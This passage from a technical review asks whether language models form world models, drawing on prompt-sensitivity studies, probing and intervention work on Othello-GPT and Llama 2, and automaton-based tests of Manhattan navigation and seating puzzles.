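*Quantifying Language Models' Sensitivity to Spurious Features in Prompt Design* (Sclar, Choi and colleagues, 2023) tested how accuracy changes when a prompt keeps the same words but its format changes, for example when a dash replaces a colon or "PASSAGE" replaces "Passage". On one task, the accuracy of a Llama 2 model with 13 billion parameters differed by 76 percentage points between the best format and the worst. This is the best-known figure for sensitivity to prompts, but it was an extreme case. The median difference across 53 tasks and several open models was 7.5 points, based on ten formats per task. For GPT-3.5, the largest difference was 56 points and the median was 6.4.

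Hua, Tang and colleagues (2025), in *Flaw or Artifact?*, argue that much of this sensitivity comes from the way researchers score answers. A common method for multiple-choice questions compares the probabilities that a model gives to the option labels, such as A, B, C and D, and counts the most probable label as the model's answer. This can go wrong if the model would naturally have started with "The answer is" or written out the option in full.

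Hua and colleagues tested seven models with 12 prompt templates. Under the probability method, the accuracy of Google's Gemma 2 on a set of science questions ranged from 25 to 90 percent across the templates, with a standard deviation of 28 points. When another language model compared Gemma's written answers with the correct ones, the standard deviation was half a point.

*Evaluating Scoring Bias in LLM-as-a-Judge* (2025) found that when language models judge answers, their scores shift with small changes to the prompt, such as the order of the scoring criteria. This matters less when the judge only has to match an answer to a known correct one. In Hua and colleagues' study, people who checked a sample of the answers mostly agreed with the judge, and a different judge gave almost the same results.

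That human check also shows how sensitive the models remain to the template. It covered 300 questions, each answered under all 12 templates. For 73 percent of the questions, the answers were either all right or all wrong. For the other 27 percent, whether the answer was right depended on the template, and on GPQA, a set of very difficult science questions, this was true of 48 percent. Random sampling is unlikely to be the cause, because the models always chose the most probable token. The 73 percent is a lenient measure of consistency, because it counts a question as consistent even if all 12 wrong answers differ.

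As in the tests by Faghih and colleagues, a steady average hid changes in individual results. Gemma's answers to 14 percent of the sampled science questions were right with some templates and wrong with others. Hua and colleagues are right that bad scoring exaggerated the swings in average accuracy, but individual answers did change with the template. Testing whether a model has a stable view of a particular fact therefore requires looking at individual questions.

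### What errors suggest about a model's beliefs

If a model gives the same wrong answer however the question is worded, and its answers to related questions fit that error, we can reasonably say that it has a false belief, at least in the sense that one stored claim affects many answers. Kunievsky and Evans regard this kind of consistency as a sign of a coherent world model. They give the example of a model trained only on economic data from 2020, whose answers about 2023 might be out of date but fit together.

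Inconsistent answers are harder to interpret. If the answers vary even when the wording stays the same, the model may be guessing or undecided between two possibilities. If it reliably gives one answer to one wording and a different answer to another, it may have stored two conflicting claims or misunderstood one of the questions. In either case, we cannot say with confidence what the model believes.

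Checking a model's answers by rewording the question can expose an unstable answer, but it will not expose a stable false belief. In *The Consistency Dilemma in LLMs*, Mancoridis and Hitzig (2026) tested the consistency of ten models, including GPT-5.2, Google's Gemini 3 Pro and Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.5. Each model had to produce something with a certain property and then judge whether it had that property. These newer models were still inconsistent on some tasks. On a scale where 0 is chance and 1 is perfect agreement, GPT-5.2 scored 0.86 when it judged its own single examples of a concept, but 0.55 when it judged its own lists of examples.

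Mancoridis and Hitzig then compared consistency with how often each model repeated medical mistakes that physicians had confirmed. The more consistent models repeated more of them, even after adjusting for accuracy on medical exam questions. The estimated odds of repeating a mistake are about 25 percent higher for a model that scores 0.2 higher on consistency.

This is weak evidence that consistency itself is harmful, since it comes from only ten models. Within a single model, consistency on a concept did not predict mistakes about that concept. The relationship also depended heavily on one test, which measured whether a model would write and then endorse an answer supported by incomplete reasoning. A model that generally tends to answer "yes" could look consistent on such a test and also approve its own errors.

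## Looking inside the model: probes and interventions

Consistency tests use only a model's answers, so they don't show whether consistent answers come from one stored fact or several. Researchers with access to the model's activations can look for the stored fact directly. They use probes to find out what information the model encodes, and interventions to find out whether it uses that information.

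### How the two methods work

Suppose we want to know whether a network that predicts moves in the board game Othello encodes what is on a particular square. We run the trained network on many games and save the activations from one layer after every move. A short program replays the same games and labels each saved vector with the true content of the square: black, white or empty. We then fit a probe to most of these pairs, without changing the network itself. A linear probe multiplies the activation vector x by a grid of weights W and converts the three resulting scores into probabilities:

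p = softmax(Wx)

If x contains 512 numbers, W contains 3 × 512 = 1,536 weights. A function with that many weights can memorise part of its training data, so we measure its accuracy on pairs we left out of training.

A probe's error rate is hard to interpret without a control. In *Emergent World Representations*, Li, Hopkins and colleagues (2022) trained such probes on an Othello network. Answering "empty" for every square would have been wrong 47 percent of the time. A linear probe on an untrained network with random parameters was wrong only about 27 percent of the time, because even that network preserves some information about the moves it receives. We should therefore credit training only with reductions in error below 27 percent.

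To intervene, we change the activations until the probe's output changes from, say, white to black, and check whether the network's next moves fit the altered board. We must predict specifically how the moves will change, because an edit that only damaged the network would also change its output. A good control is an edit of the same size in a direction unrelated to the probe.

### The board inside Othello-GPT

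In Othello, two players take turns placing black and white discs on an eight-by-eight board. Each new disc must trap a line of the opponent's discs between itself and another disc of its own colour, and the trapped discs then change colour. A list of moves therefore directly shows which squares are occupied, but not the colour of the disc on each square.

Li, Hopkins and colleagues trained Othello-GPT, an eight-layer transformer, on 20 million games of random legal moves. Each move was one of 60 tokens, and nothing in the data indicated that C4 is next to C5. The trained network's top prediction for the next move was illegal 0.01 percent of the time, compared with 93 percent before training. To rule out memorisation, they trained another copy on data with no games that opened with C5, one of the four possible first moves. Its error rate was 0.02 percent.

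Linear probes gave little evidence of a board, since their error never fell below 20 percent, not much better than the control. Adding one layer to the probes cut the error to 1.7 percent at best. On the untrained network, the extra layer barely helped and the error stayed above 25 percent, so the probe could not have worked out the board by itself from a random network's activations.

The team then edited the encoded board, for example by changing the disc on E6 from white to black. They had to repeat the edit in each later layer because those layers also used information from before the edit. For an edited board with N legal moves, they took the network's N most probable moves and counted the illegal moves in that set and the legal moves missing from it. The average was 0.12 errors per board, compared with 2.68 without the edit. Each illegal move in the set takes the place of a legal one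 and counts as two errors, so at most 6 percent of the edited boards had any error.

The method worked just as well on boards that no legal game can produce, with 0.06 errors compared with 2.59. This is the study's most persuasive result because the training games could not have contained such positions, so the network could not have memorised the right moves for them.

### A simpler code

Nanda, Lee and Wattenberg (2023), in *Emergent Linear Representations in World Models of Self-Supervised Sequence Models*, found that the labels caused the linear probes' poor results, which had suggested that the network encoded the board in a complicated way. They trained linear probes to read whether a disc belonged to the player about to move ("mine") or to the opponent ("yours"), instead of whether it was black or white. Accuracy rose from about 75 percent to as much as 99.6 percent.

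The choice of labels can determine whether a linear probe succeeds. Let m be +1 if a disc is "mine" and −1 if it is "yours", and let t be +1 on black's turn and −1 on white's. The disc's colour is then c = m × t, where +1 means black. A linear probe can only add up weighted activations, and no weighted sum of m and t gives their product. If the network encodes m, a linear probe for colour must fail, even though the network has all the information needed to determine the colour.

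The new labels also made editing simpler. Nanda and colleagues changed the network's internal board by adding a single vector to the activations in each layer, and the network then made 0.10 errors per board. When they erased a disc instead, it made 0.02. Their work confirmed that the network represents the board and uses that representation, and showed that a probe can fail simply because researchers chose the wrong labels.

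It also produced the first sign that the network does not always choose moves from the board alone. If the network always worked out the board and then chose legal moves from it, the complete board should appear in an earlier layer than the moves. From about the middle of the game, the correct moves sometimes appeared first, and this became more common towards the end. Nanda and colleagues suggest that simpler rules are enough by then, because almost every empty square is a legal move. Editing the board still worked in these late positions, with 0.112 errors compared with 1.988, so the network seems to use both the board and the simpler rules.

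### Many local rules

Later researchers asked how the network computes the board, since an eight-layer transformer can't make 60 updates in a row, one for each move. *Automatically Finding Rule-Based Neurons in OthelloGPT* (Singh, Wen and colleagues, 2025) describes a neuron that Lin and colleagues had found a year earlier. If A4 was just played and B4 and C4 are occupied, the neuron marks B4, C4 and D4 as the opponent's. This rule is often right, because a disc at the edge tends to capture its neighbours. But it is wrong whenever D4 is empty, since the move then captures nothing along that row, and other neurons have to correct the mistake.

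Singh and colleagues looked for such rules automatically. For each neuron, they fitted a decision tree, a short series of yes-or-no questions about the board, to predict the neuron's activity. In the sixth of the eight layers (layer 5, counting from zero), the trees explained more than 70 percent of the variation in activity for 913 of 2,048 neurons. Many of these neurons respond to a particular line of discs that makes a particular move legal.

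Singh and colleagues then switched off the neurons for one such line. For the 48 squares outside the centre of the board, this reduced the probability of the move to below 1 percent of its original value in 7.7 percent of cases. When a different line made the same move legal, the probability fell that far in only 0.8 percent of cases. The neurons therefore do roughly what the trees describe. But in most cases the move remained fairly probable, so the network must have other ways of predicting it. One possibility they mention is a mechanism that tracks changes of ownership across the whole board, which their trees cannot capture.

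Othello-GPT seems to both track states and use a bag of heuristics, which we earlier treated as alternatives. Many of its partial rules work out the board, and others use the board to find legal moves. It can still have a world model under the definition by Li, Viégas and Wattenberg, which concerns what a network represents, not how it arrives at that representation. They describe the network as having a world model but also relying on brittle heuristics. These heuristics count more against it if a world model is defined as a compact set of general rules.

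According to Singh and colleagues, Hazineh and co-workers found a linear encoding of the board even in a single-layer transformer. Millière and Buckner report that shallow networks don't use this encoding to choose moves but deeper ones do, a difference that probing alone would not have revealed. In *Revisiting the Othello World Model Hypothesis*, Yuan and Søgaard (2025) trained seven language models on Othello, including Llama 2 and Qwen2.5, and found that they learned the layout of the board. The finding therefore extends beyond one small network, but all these models were trained on Othello records, which are rare in ordinary text.

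### Places and dates in Llama 2

In *Language Models Represent Space and Time*, Gurnee and Tegmark (2023) tested whether models trained on ordinary text encode locations and dates. They gave Meta's Llama 2 models the names of about 40,000 places around the world and trained linear probes to predict latitude and longitude from the activations at the end of each name. For the largest model, the probe explained 91 percent of the variation in the coordinates of places not used to train it (R² = 0.91). Other probes predicted the years historical figures died (R² = 0.84) and the years songs, films and books came out (R² = 0.89). Larger models did better than smaller ones, and more complicated probes improved the results very little.

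The probe could reach the high R² for places even if the model had no map. Suppose the activations encode only which country a place is in. The probe could then learn each country's average latitude and predict it for every place there. If nine tenths of the variation in latitude is between countries, this would give an R² of 0.9, even though only the probe would contain the latitudes.

Gurnee and Tegmark tested for this problem by leaving whole countries out of the probe's training data. For each place, they calculated the share of other places whose predicted positions were closer to its true location than its own predicted position was. Lower scores are better, and guessing gives 0.5. For the largest model, the average score was 0.07 when the probe had trained on other places in the same country, and 0.16 when it had not. The probe tended to put an unseen country in the right direction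 from the others but in the wrong position. This suggests that the activations encode more than country membership. However, Gurnee and Tegmark call the evidence weak, because the model could have yes-or-no features for regions of other sizes.

The results for New York City were much worse, with an R² of 0.36. When the probe had not trained on a borough, the score for places in it was 0.43, close to guessing. Many of these places are obscure, so Llama 2 may not have learned where they are. But we would also expect these results if the model represents roughly which region a place belongs to and little about positions within it.

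A second objection, from Li, Viégas and Wattenberg, is that the map may already be in the data, in counts of which words occur together. Gurnee and Tegmark cite earlier work that recovered the relative positions of places from such counts, and one study mapped Middle-earth this way from the text of *The Lord of the Rings*. Gurnee and Tegmark reply that these studies covered at most a few hundred well-known cities and found fairly weak correlations.

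The strength of the objection depends on what we count as the data. If we count only the network's input, the data is just a name such as "Caspian Sea". No weighted sum of its tokens is likely to give accurate coordinates, so the network must have added the information from its parameters. If we count the whole training text, much of the map may already have been there in a simple form, and training might have done little more than compress it. Researchers could settle this by training the same probe on word counts for the same 40,000 places and comparing the results.

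The evidence that the model uses these codes is weaker than for Othello. Gurnee and Tegmark found individual neurons that track place or time. In the smallest Llama 2 model, they fixed one time neuron at various values while the model completed sentences saying that a famous song, film or book "was written in 19". This changed the decade the model predicted. They also tested nine other neurons in the same layer for comparison. The experiment shows that the neuron can influence a date, but not that the model uses a timeline to work out, for example, whether two writers could have met.

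### Above, below and beside

The relations between places or objects matter as much as their positions. In *Linear Spatial World Models Emerge in Large Language Models*, Tehenan, Moya and colleagues (2025) gave a small Llama 3.2 model sentences such as "The cup is above the table." Linear probes identified the relation almost perfectly. This is unsurprising, because a probe could have found the word "above" in the raw input.

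A more informative question is whether the codes for different relations are arranged like directions in space, with opposite relations pointing in opposite directions. On a scale where 1 means exactly opposite, "left" and "right" scored 0.96 in one of the later layers, "above" and "below" 0.45, and "in front" and "behind" only 0.11. When Tehenan and colleagues kept only the few dimensions in which the activations varied most, all three pairs scored above 0.97. The codes for combinations such as "above and right" came close to the sum of the codes for their parts only after this step.

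Reducing the number of dimensions raises such scores by itself. Two random directions in three dimensions have an average score of 0.5 if we ignore the sign, while in thousands of dimensions the average is close to zero. The scores above 0.97 are still well above chance, so some orderly arrangement probably exists. But it makes up a small part of the activations, and only the left-right axis is clear without reducing the dimensions.

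Tehenan and colleagues also added the vector for a relation to the activations, and concluded from the changes in output that the model uses this arrangement. They counted an edit as successful if the output contained the word for the new relation, so adding a vector for "above" might succeed simply by making that word more probable. A harder test would be to ask the model where the table is in relation to the cup. If the edit changed the model's representation so that the cup was below the table instead of above it, the answer should change from "below" to "above".

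### A map that is present but unused

In the experiments so far, the models learned their world during training. Lepori, Linzen and colleagues (2026), in *Language Models Struggle to Use Representations Learned In-Context*, tested worlds that exist only in the prompt. They arranged unrelated words on a grid of four by four or five by five squares, or along a line, and gave four open models with 4 to 27 billion parameters a long list of words. The lists for grids came from a random walk between neighbouring squares. As the list grows, the activations for neighbouring words become more alike. One measure of this is

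E = Σ(neighbours) ‖hᵢ − hⱼ‖² / Σ(all pairs) ‖hᵢ − hⱼ‖²

where hᵢ is the average activation vector for word i. The value falls as the layout of the vectors comes to resemble the grid.

The models reliably continued the walk when the list was the start of their own answer. When the same list was in the user's message and they had to name the next word in a reply, they often failed, although their activations reflected the grid equally well. A model can continue a walk by repeating a word that followed the current one earlier in the list, so even the successes may not have depended on the grid.

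A second task required the model to use the grid. After the walk, the prompt gave examples of a rule, such as moving two squares down, and asked the model to apply it to a new word. The best results were around 40 percent on the smaller grid. When Lepori and colleagues listed the coordinates of every word, some models scored above 75 percent, so they could learn the rule. The grid was also encoded more weakly in the activations for the example words than in those for the walk. Lepori and colleagues call such representations "inert", meaning that a researcher can read them but the model cannot apply them to a new task.

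Better prompts can partly overcome this. In *Few-Shot Demonstrations Elicit the Use of In-Context World Representations in LLMs*, Matsutani, Kojima and colleagues (2026) put up to 32 solved examples before the task, each with different words on the squares. Accuracy rose, but probes could read the grid no better. The researchers then compared the damage from removing the part of the activations that encoded the grid with the damage from removing an equally large random part. The difference was greater when the prompt included solved examples, which suggests that the models were using the grid more. The researchers add that the models may also have learned shortcuts from the examples, such as eliminating unlikely words.

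Outside researchers cannot read the activations of most leading models, but they can ask a model to describe what it has worked out. Lepori and colleagues gave Google's Gemini 2.5 Pro and Flash, both from 2025, random walks on grids and asked them to describe the underlying structure. Most answers mentioned a grid of the right size, which counted as correct even if the words were in the wrong places. When these models and OpenAI's GPT-5 had to apply a rule, their accuracy fell sharply on grids, although some did fairly well on lines. When given the layout explicitly, both Gemini models applied the rule almost perfectly.

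A model that can report a structure may therefore be unable to use it. The Gemini models could often name the grid but not navigate it, perhaps because naming its size takes much less information than locating 16 or 25 words. Their descriptions are also weak evidence about their activations, since a reasoning model can work out the answer in its written steps. A correct description shows only that the information was available somewhere in the process, and the activations may contain information that the model fails to describe.

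### The three tests applied

The table applies the conditions from the definition by Li, Viégas and Wattenberg. A world model must be "learned" (no simple function can extract it from the input), "emergent" (no simple function can extract it from the output) and "causal" (it affects the output).

| What the probe reads | Learned | Emergent | Causal |
|---|---|---|---|
| Othello board | Yes for the owner of a disc; no for empty squares, which follow directly from the list of moves | Probably, since different boards can allow the same moves | Yes, in networks with enough layers |
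| Places and dates | Yes if the input is only the name; disputed if it includes the training text | Unclear, since a high probability of "France" after "Paris" already gives a rough location | Partly, from edits to single neurons |
| Spatial relations | No for the relation, which the sentence states; possibly for the arrangement of opposites | Untested | Partly, but the test may only detect a more probable word |
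| Grid described by a walk | Doubtful, since neighbouring words are next to each other in the prompt | Doubtful, since good predictions of the next word also reveal its neighbours | Weakly, and more with solved examples |

### From small networks to large ones

Only the Othello board comes close to passing all three tests, and Othello-GPT differs from a commercial language model in ways that probably helped. It has 25.3 million parameters, according to *From States to Dynamics* (2026), and uses all of them for one game with 64 squares. The largest Llama 2 model has nearly 2,800 times as many, but they have to cover every subject people write about. A general model may have room for only crude world models of most domains, or may perform well enough without them.

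The training data also affect how well a probe can recover the board. Random legal games cover the possible positions widely, and predicting their moves requires knowing only which moves are legal. Li, Hopkins and colleagues trained a second network of the same design on about 112,000 games by human players. It made illegal moves 5 percent of the time, and the best probe for the board had an error of 9.4 percent, compared with 1.7 percent for the network trained on random games. We can't tell how much of the difference came from having fewer games and how much from the players' strategies. But ordinary text resembles the human games more than the random ones, because people write for a purpose, return to the same subjects and rarely write about others.

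Probes are also harder to interpret in large models. Matsutani and colleagues found that adding solved examples to the prompt changed which directions in the activations represented the grid, so a probe trained with one number of examples worked less well with another. Results from one kind of prompt may therefore not hold for other kinds. Researchers also have to decide what to look for. In Othello, they could list everything on the board and still chose labels that hid the model's representation of it. Nobody has such a list for medicine or law, so a failed probe there is weak evidence that the model lacks a world model. A successful intervention is much better evidence that it has one, but only for the fact that was edited and for prompts like those in the experiment.

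## Tests against a known map or set of rules

In some domains researchers know every rule, so they can check a model's output directly, without deciding which facts to look for in its activations. Vafa and colleagues built such a test around their definition of a world model and applied it to networks that give directions in Manhattan. They concluded that the networks had incoherent maps, even though nearly every turn the networks suggested was legal. Another team later looked inside one of these networks and found a good map.

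### Why checking one move at a time is not enough

The test applies the automaton definition introduced earlier. Let W(s) be the set of all valid continuations after a valid sequence s, and let M(s) be the set of continuations the model can generate after s. The model recovers the automaton if

M(s) = W(s) for every valid sequence s

A model that allows exactly the legal next steps after every valid sequence has recovered the automaton, because a long continuation is a chain of single steps. This suggests an easy test, which earlier researchers used for chess and Othello. They gave a model many valid sequences and counted how often the next move it ranked most likely was legal.

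However, a model that makes correct predictions after nearly every sequence may still be far from recovering the automaton. Vafa and colleagues illustrate this with a version of Connect-4 in which two players drop discs into seven columns until the board is full, even if someone gets four in a row. The only illegal move is to choose a full column. A program that picks columns at random has no information about the board, but if each column holds 1,000 discs, its move is legal in more than 99 percent of positions.

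The Myhill-Nerode theorem, a 1950s result about automata, suggests a better test. If two states are really different, at least one continuation is valid from one of them and invalid from the other. In the five-square corridor, squares 2 and 3 both allow L, R and S, so testing only the next move cannot show whether a model distinguishes them. But LL is legal only from square 3, because the second step from square 2 runs into the wall. In Connect-4, such differences can take more moves to appear. For one pair of boards, the shortest continuation that separates them is four moves long, and about 8.8 × 10²⁷ continuations of 29 moves are legal from both.

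Vafa and colleagues turn this idea into two kinds of score. Compression measures whether a model allows the same continuations after sequences that end in the same state. RL and LR both return the counter to square 3, so a model that allows LL after one should allow it after the other. Distinction measures whether the model correctly separates sequences that end in different states. L and S end on squares 2 and 3, so LL is allowed after S but not after L. Distinction recall is the share of such real differences that the model reproduces, and distinction precision is the share of the differences the model makes that are real. The random Connect-4 player gets a perfect compression score because it treats all sequences alike, but its distinction recall is zero.

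A trained network gives every move at least a tiny probability, so researchers need a cut-off to decide which moves count as allowed. Vafa and colleagues mostly used 1 percent. To measure compression, they took each pair of sequences, sampled 30 continuations after one and checked them after the other. The pair failed if any move in any continuation fell below the cut-off. Under this strict standard, half of all pairs fail if each continuation independently has a 2.3 percent chance of containing such a move, since 0.977³⁰ is about 0.50. For continuations of 50 moves, a 2.3 percent chance corresponds to roughly one failing move in 2,000.

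### Directions for Manhattan

The map has 4,580 intersections and 9,846 street segments. Each training sequence starts with an origin and a destination, lists the compass direction of each move, such as N or SW, and ends with a stop marker. It does not include the intersections along the way. Each state consists of the current intersection and the destination, so there are about 21 million states.

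Vafa and colleagues made three training sets. The first contained the shortest routes between the start and end points of real taxi rides. For the second, they added random delays to the streets, as traffic would, so the set included several efficient routes for the same trip. The third contained random walks, with each walk's endpoint as its destination. They trained transformers from scratch on each set. The largest transformer had 1.5 billion parameters.

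| Training routes | Legal next turns | Intersection read correctly by a probe | Compression | Distinction recall | Valid routes with 1% random detours | Valid routes with 75% random detours |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Shortest | Nearly 100% | 91% | 0.10 | 0.20 | 69% | 0% |
| Shortest with random delays | Nearly 100% | 92% | 0.05 | 0.24 | 52% | 0% |
| Random walks | Nearly 100% | 99% | 0.50 | 1.00 | 99% | 74% |

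When no detours were imposed, all three models produced valid routes for 96 to 99 percent of new trips, and the model trained on shortest routes found the shortest one 97 percent of the time. The compression scores were much worse and depended on the cut-off. With a cut-off of one in a million, the random-walk model's compression score rose to 0.99, but its distinction recall fell to 0.11. No cut-off Vafa and colleagues tried gave any model good scores on every measure.

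In the detour test, the researchers sometimes replaced the model's turn with a random legal one. The average shortest route in the training data has about 38 turns. If each turn has a 1 percent chance of being replaced, about 68 percent of routes of that length have no detour. The model trained on shortest routes completed 69 percent of its routes at that rate, so it seems to have failed on almost every route with a detour. The model trained on random walks completed 97 percent of its routes even when half the turns were replaced.

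To visualise the models' maps, Vafa and colleagues had each model generate routes for 6,400 random trips, then tried to draw a street map on which those routes would be possible. Their program kept the real intersections and added a false street only when a model made a turn that no real street allowed. The random-walk model's map included a street labelled northwest that ran east, and many streets that would have needed flyovers. As a control, the researchers added random errors to correct routes at the model's error rate. The resulting map looked much more like Manhattan, so they concluded that occasional errors could not explain the model's map.

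### The map inside the network

Beckmann, Queloz and Freitas (2026), in *World Modeling in Transformers*, examined the activations of the random-walk model. For each intersection, they averaged the activations from many visits and subtracted the average over all intersections. The resulting vector is the network's code for that intersection. They then read the taxi's position during a new ride by finding the code that best matched the current activations. In layer 18 of 48, this method was correct at least 90 percent of the time for 99.6 percent of intersections.

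The researchers then tested whether the network uses these codes. For example, if the taxi was one move south of its destination and should go north, they subtracted the code for its intersection and added the code for one just west of the destination, from which the taxi should go east. In 200 such tests, the network gave the right move for the new position 93 percent of the time. It never gave that move without the edit, and gave it only 8 percent of the time when the researchers used codes for random intersections. Across the whole city, the edit worked in more than half of the trials for 94 percent of the intersections they could test.

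A map also needs connections between places. Beckmann and colleagues trained one probe for each compass direction to predict from the network's activations which intersection a move in that direction would reach. For starting points left out of the probes' training, 89.2 percent of the predictions were correct. The network therefore encodes most of the street plan as well as the taxi's position.

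The network relies heavily on its own earlier estimates of its position, although it could work out its position from the whole list of moves each time. When the researchers erased the position codes from earlier moves on rides of about 30 moves, the accuracy of its current position estimate fell from 99.8 to 14.8 percent. When they kept the codes from the last six moves, accuracy was 91.7 percent.

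The network also has what Beckmann and colleagues call a goal compass, a part of the activations that encodes the direction of the destination. When they removed it, the network still made legal moves but often failed to reach its destination on long trips. More than 99 percent of moves were still legal, but the share of trips of at least 18 moves that reached the destination fell from 94 to 23 percent.

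### How a good map can lead to illegal turns

The network's activation vectors have 1,600 dimensions but store codes for more than 4,500 intersections, so the codes cannot all be at right angles to one another. Networks can represent more features than they have dimensions by giving the features overlapping directions, which is called superposition. This can work well if only a few features are active at a time, and a taxi is at only one intersection at a time. In this network, most of the variation between codes lies in 244 dimensions, and the angle between a code and its nearest neighbour averages 48 degrees.

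Overlap makes it easier to confuse two intersections when the signal is weak. Suppose the network marks the taxi's position with strength s along the code for the true intersection. A code at an angle θ to it then automatically gets a score of s cos θ, so the true intersection leads by

s(1 − cos θ)

At 48 degrees, the lead is about a third of s, which is 133 if s is 400 and 66 if s is 200. Random fluctuations that hardly matter when s is 400 can put the wrong intersection ahead when s is 200, and the network then outputs a turn for that intersection instead of the one where the taxi is.

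Most of these mistakes are harmless because intersections with the same legal turns tend to have similar codes, so a turn that is legal at the mistaken intersection is usually legal at the true one. The network can then recover by using its record of recent positions. When the signal is weaker, the network may confuse the true intersection with a less similar one, and its turn is more likely to be illegal.

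The random trips used to draw the maps were unusually hard. Their destinations were typically 32 moves from the origin, compared with nine for the training rides. The network had also learned from random walks, so it wandered and could still be far from its destination after 60 moves. States at least 60 moves into a ride and at least 20 moves from the destination made up 0.1 percent of the states in ordinary rides and 5.4 percent of those in the random trips, but they accounted for 57 percent of the failures. Beckmann and colleagues found that the position signal was much weaker in these states.

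As a check, the researchers added the code for the true intersection after every move. The share of random trips with no illegal turn rose from 91.5 to 97.3 percent, eliminating about two thirds of the failures. Because they supplied the correct position, the result doesn't show that the network could have found it on its own. But a network with a badly wrong map would have kept making illegal turns even when given the correct position.

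The same edit helped less on the other tests. The success rate with frequent detours rose from 63.1 to 71.9 percent, and compression rose from 0.524 to 0.691. Either losing its position explains only part of the network's poor results on those tests, or the edit did not fully correct the problem. The unedited network also failed on about a tenth of detour rides by stopping in the wrong place rather than making an illegal turn.

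Beckmann and colleagues checked 146 pairs of routes that end at the same intersection. The network's activations encoded the correct intersection at the end of both routes in every pair, including the 94 pairs that failed the compression test. The low compression score therefore probably does not mean that the network fails to recognise when two routes lead to the same place. When they kept pairs of routes fixed and changed only the destination, the score was 0.98 for destinations up to four moves away and 0.17 for those more than 60 moves away. The score seems to depend mostly on how far the network can continue a route before it loses its position.

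A high score can also be misleading. Early in the training of a similar network, compression briefly reached 0.40, although fewer than 2 percent of rides stayed on real streets. The network treated two routes alike because it continued both wrongly. Compression is therefore informative only if the model also navigates reasonably well.

The random-walk model fails the automaton definition, which allows no mistakes. It nearly meets the definition based on internal representations, since a simple function can read the position from them and changing the position there changes the next move. The two groups' results are compatible, but Vafa and colleagues' phrase "very far from recovering the true street map" is a poor description of what this network learned.

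### Efficient routes produce poor maps

The original conclusion holds up better for the other two models. By the same 90 percent standard, Beckmann and colleagues could read only 12.7 percent of intersections from the model trained on shortest routes and 17.1 percent from the one trained with random delays. Their probes for street connections were right 23.5 percent of the time for the first model and 12.2 percent for the second.

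These models do encode something about position. Editing the encoded position raised the share of moves that matched the new location from 4 to 27 percent in the first model and from 6 to 32 percent in the second, compared with more than 80 percent for models trained on random walks. In a separate experiment on the shortest-route model, a trained probe read the position correctly 92 percent of the time, compared with 54 percent for the averaging method, but edits based on the probe worked less well than edits based on averages. A probe's accuracy can therefore overstate how much the network uses its map. Both models had a fairly accurate goal compass, which may help explain how they managed familiar kinds of trip with such poor maps.

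The amount of data does not explain the difference. The model trained with random delays processed about 8.4 billion tokens, counting repeats, and the random-walk model 4.7 billion. Both have 1.5 billion parameters, but they were trained on different kinds of routes. Efficient routes contain few turns away from the destination, so they provide little evidence about where such turns lead or whether they are legal.

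Training only on efficient routes does not teach a model to generate inefficient ones, but the automaton definition penalises the model for leaving them out. This objection to the test does not explain the detour results, because the model had to continue from a real intersection to a real destination. It also does not fully explain the compression scores, because any two routes that have reached the same place and have the same destination share the same shortest continuation.

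The Othello networks show the same pattern. Vafa and colleagues measured a compression score of 0.98 for the network trained on random games, whose internal board we discussed earlier, and 0.00 for the one trained on championship games. When they replaced one move in ten with a random legal move, the first network still completed 97 percent of games without an illegal move, while the second completed only 5 percent.

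Changing the training method has helped less than changing the data. In *Toward Consistent World Models with Multi-Token Prediction and Latent Semantic Enhancement*, Zhong, Liao and colleagues (2026) retrained networks on the shortest routes and had some of the networks predict several future tokens at once. Compression was 0.108 with ordinary training and 0.143 with their best method. The share of valid routes with 1 percent detours rose only from 69 to 73 percent.

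*Next-Latent Prediction Transformers Learn Compact World Models* (Teoh, Tomar and colleagues, 2025) trained smaller networks on the random walks, going through the data six times instead of once. With ordinary training, compression was 0.65, and 85 percent of routes were valid when three quarters of the turns were random detours. The paper's own method also trains the network to predict its next activations from its current ones and the next token, which rewards it for updating a state consistently. This raised compression to 0.71 and valid routes to 95 percent. When Beckmann and colleagues tested both networks with the original code, they measured compression of 0.523 and 0.556. Teoh and colleagues also tested a third training method, which produced a network that scored 0.32 on compression but completed 87 percent of routes with detours, slightly more than with ordinary training. Compression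 scores are therefore hard to compare across studies and do not reliably predict how well a network handles detours.

### Seating puzzles for language models

All of these networks learned from a single kind of sequence. Vafa and colleagues also tested eight general language models on puzzles in which three people sit in three seats. The state is the set of arrangements that fit the statements so far. "A is in seat 1, and B is in seat 2" leaves the same single arrangement as "B is in seat 2, and C is in seat 3", so a model should accept exactly the same further statements after either one.

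The researchers could not read the probabilities of every possible continuation, so they asked the models whether particular statements were still possible and let them reason step by step. In the compression test, they tried up to five further statements with each pair of prompts, and the pair failed if the model's answers for the two prompts differed on any statement.

| Model | Puzzles solved | Compression | Distinction recall |
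|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 2 (70B) | 77% | 0.08 | 0.42 |
| Llama 3 (8B) | 85% | 0.18 | 0.23 |
| Llama 3 (70B) | 98% | 0.25 | 0.57 |
| Mixtral 8x22B | 88% | 0.35 | 0.57 |
| Qwen 1.5 (72B) | 88% | 0.21 | 0.56 |
| Qwen 1.5 (110B) | 98% | 0.53 | 0.53 |
| GPT-3.5 | 83% | 0.33 | 0.18 |
| GPT-4 | 100% | 0.21 | 0.56 |

GPT-4 solved every puzzle whose statements settled the whole arrangement, but passed the compression test for only 21 percent of the states. The failure rate overstates how often GPT-4 contradicted itself, because a single disagreement is enough to fail. If the answers about the five statements are independent, it contradicted itself on about 27 percent of them, since 0.73⁵ is about 0.21. That is still high for a world with only six possible arrangements. Some of the contradictions may have come from the wording of the question, since a model could interpret "possible" differently from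 one prompt to the next. Researchers outside OpenAI can't check this as Beckmann and colleagues did for Manhattan, because they don't have access to GPT-4's activations.

The larger models looked more capable in other tests from the same period. *Exploring State Tracking Capabilities of Large Language Models* (2025) reports that GPT-4 and the largest Llama 3 model it tested could follow a state through up to ten updates, especially when they wrote out intermediate steps. GPT-3.5 and the 8-billion-parameter Llama 3 struggled after a certain number of updates. In these tasks the model has to give the current state, whereas in the seating test it has to work out what could still be true, so the results do not contradict each other. All eight models in the table date from 2024 or earlier, so their scores are a poor guide to current systems.

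### Searching for sequences that cause errors

Random tests can miss rare mistakes, so Balogh and Jelasity (2026) search for them in chess-playing models in *Verification of the Implicit World Model in a Generative Model*. Their opponent plays only legal moves, choosing those most likely to provoke an illegal reply from the model. If the opponent succeeds, the model is not "sound", meaning that it sometimes breaks the rules after a legal sequence of moves.

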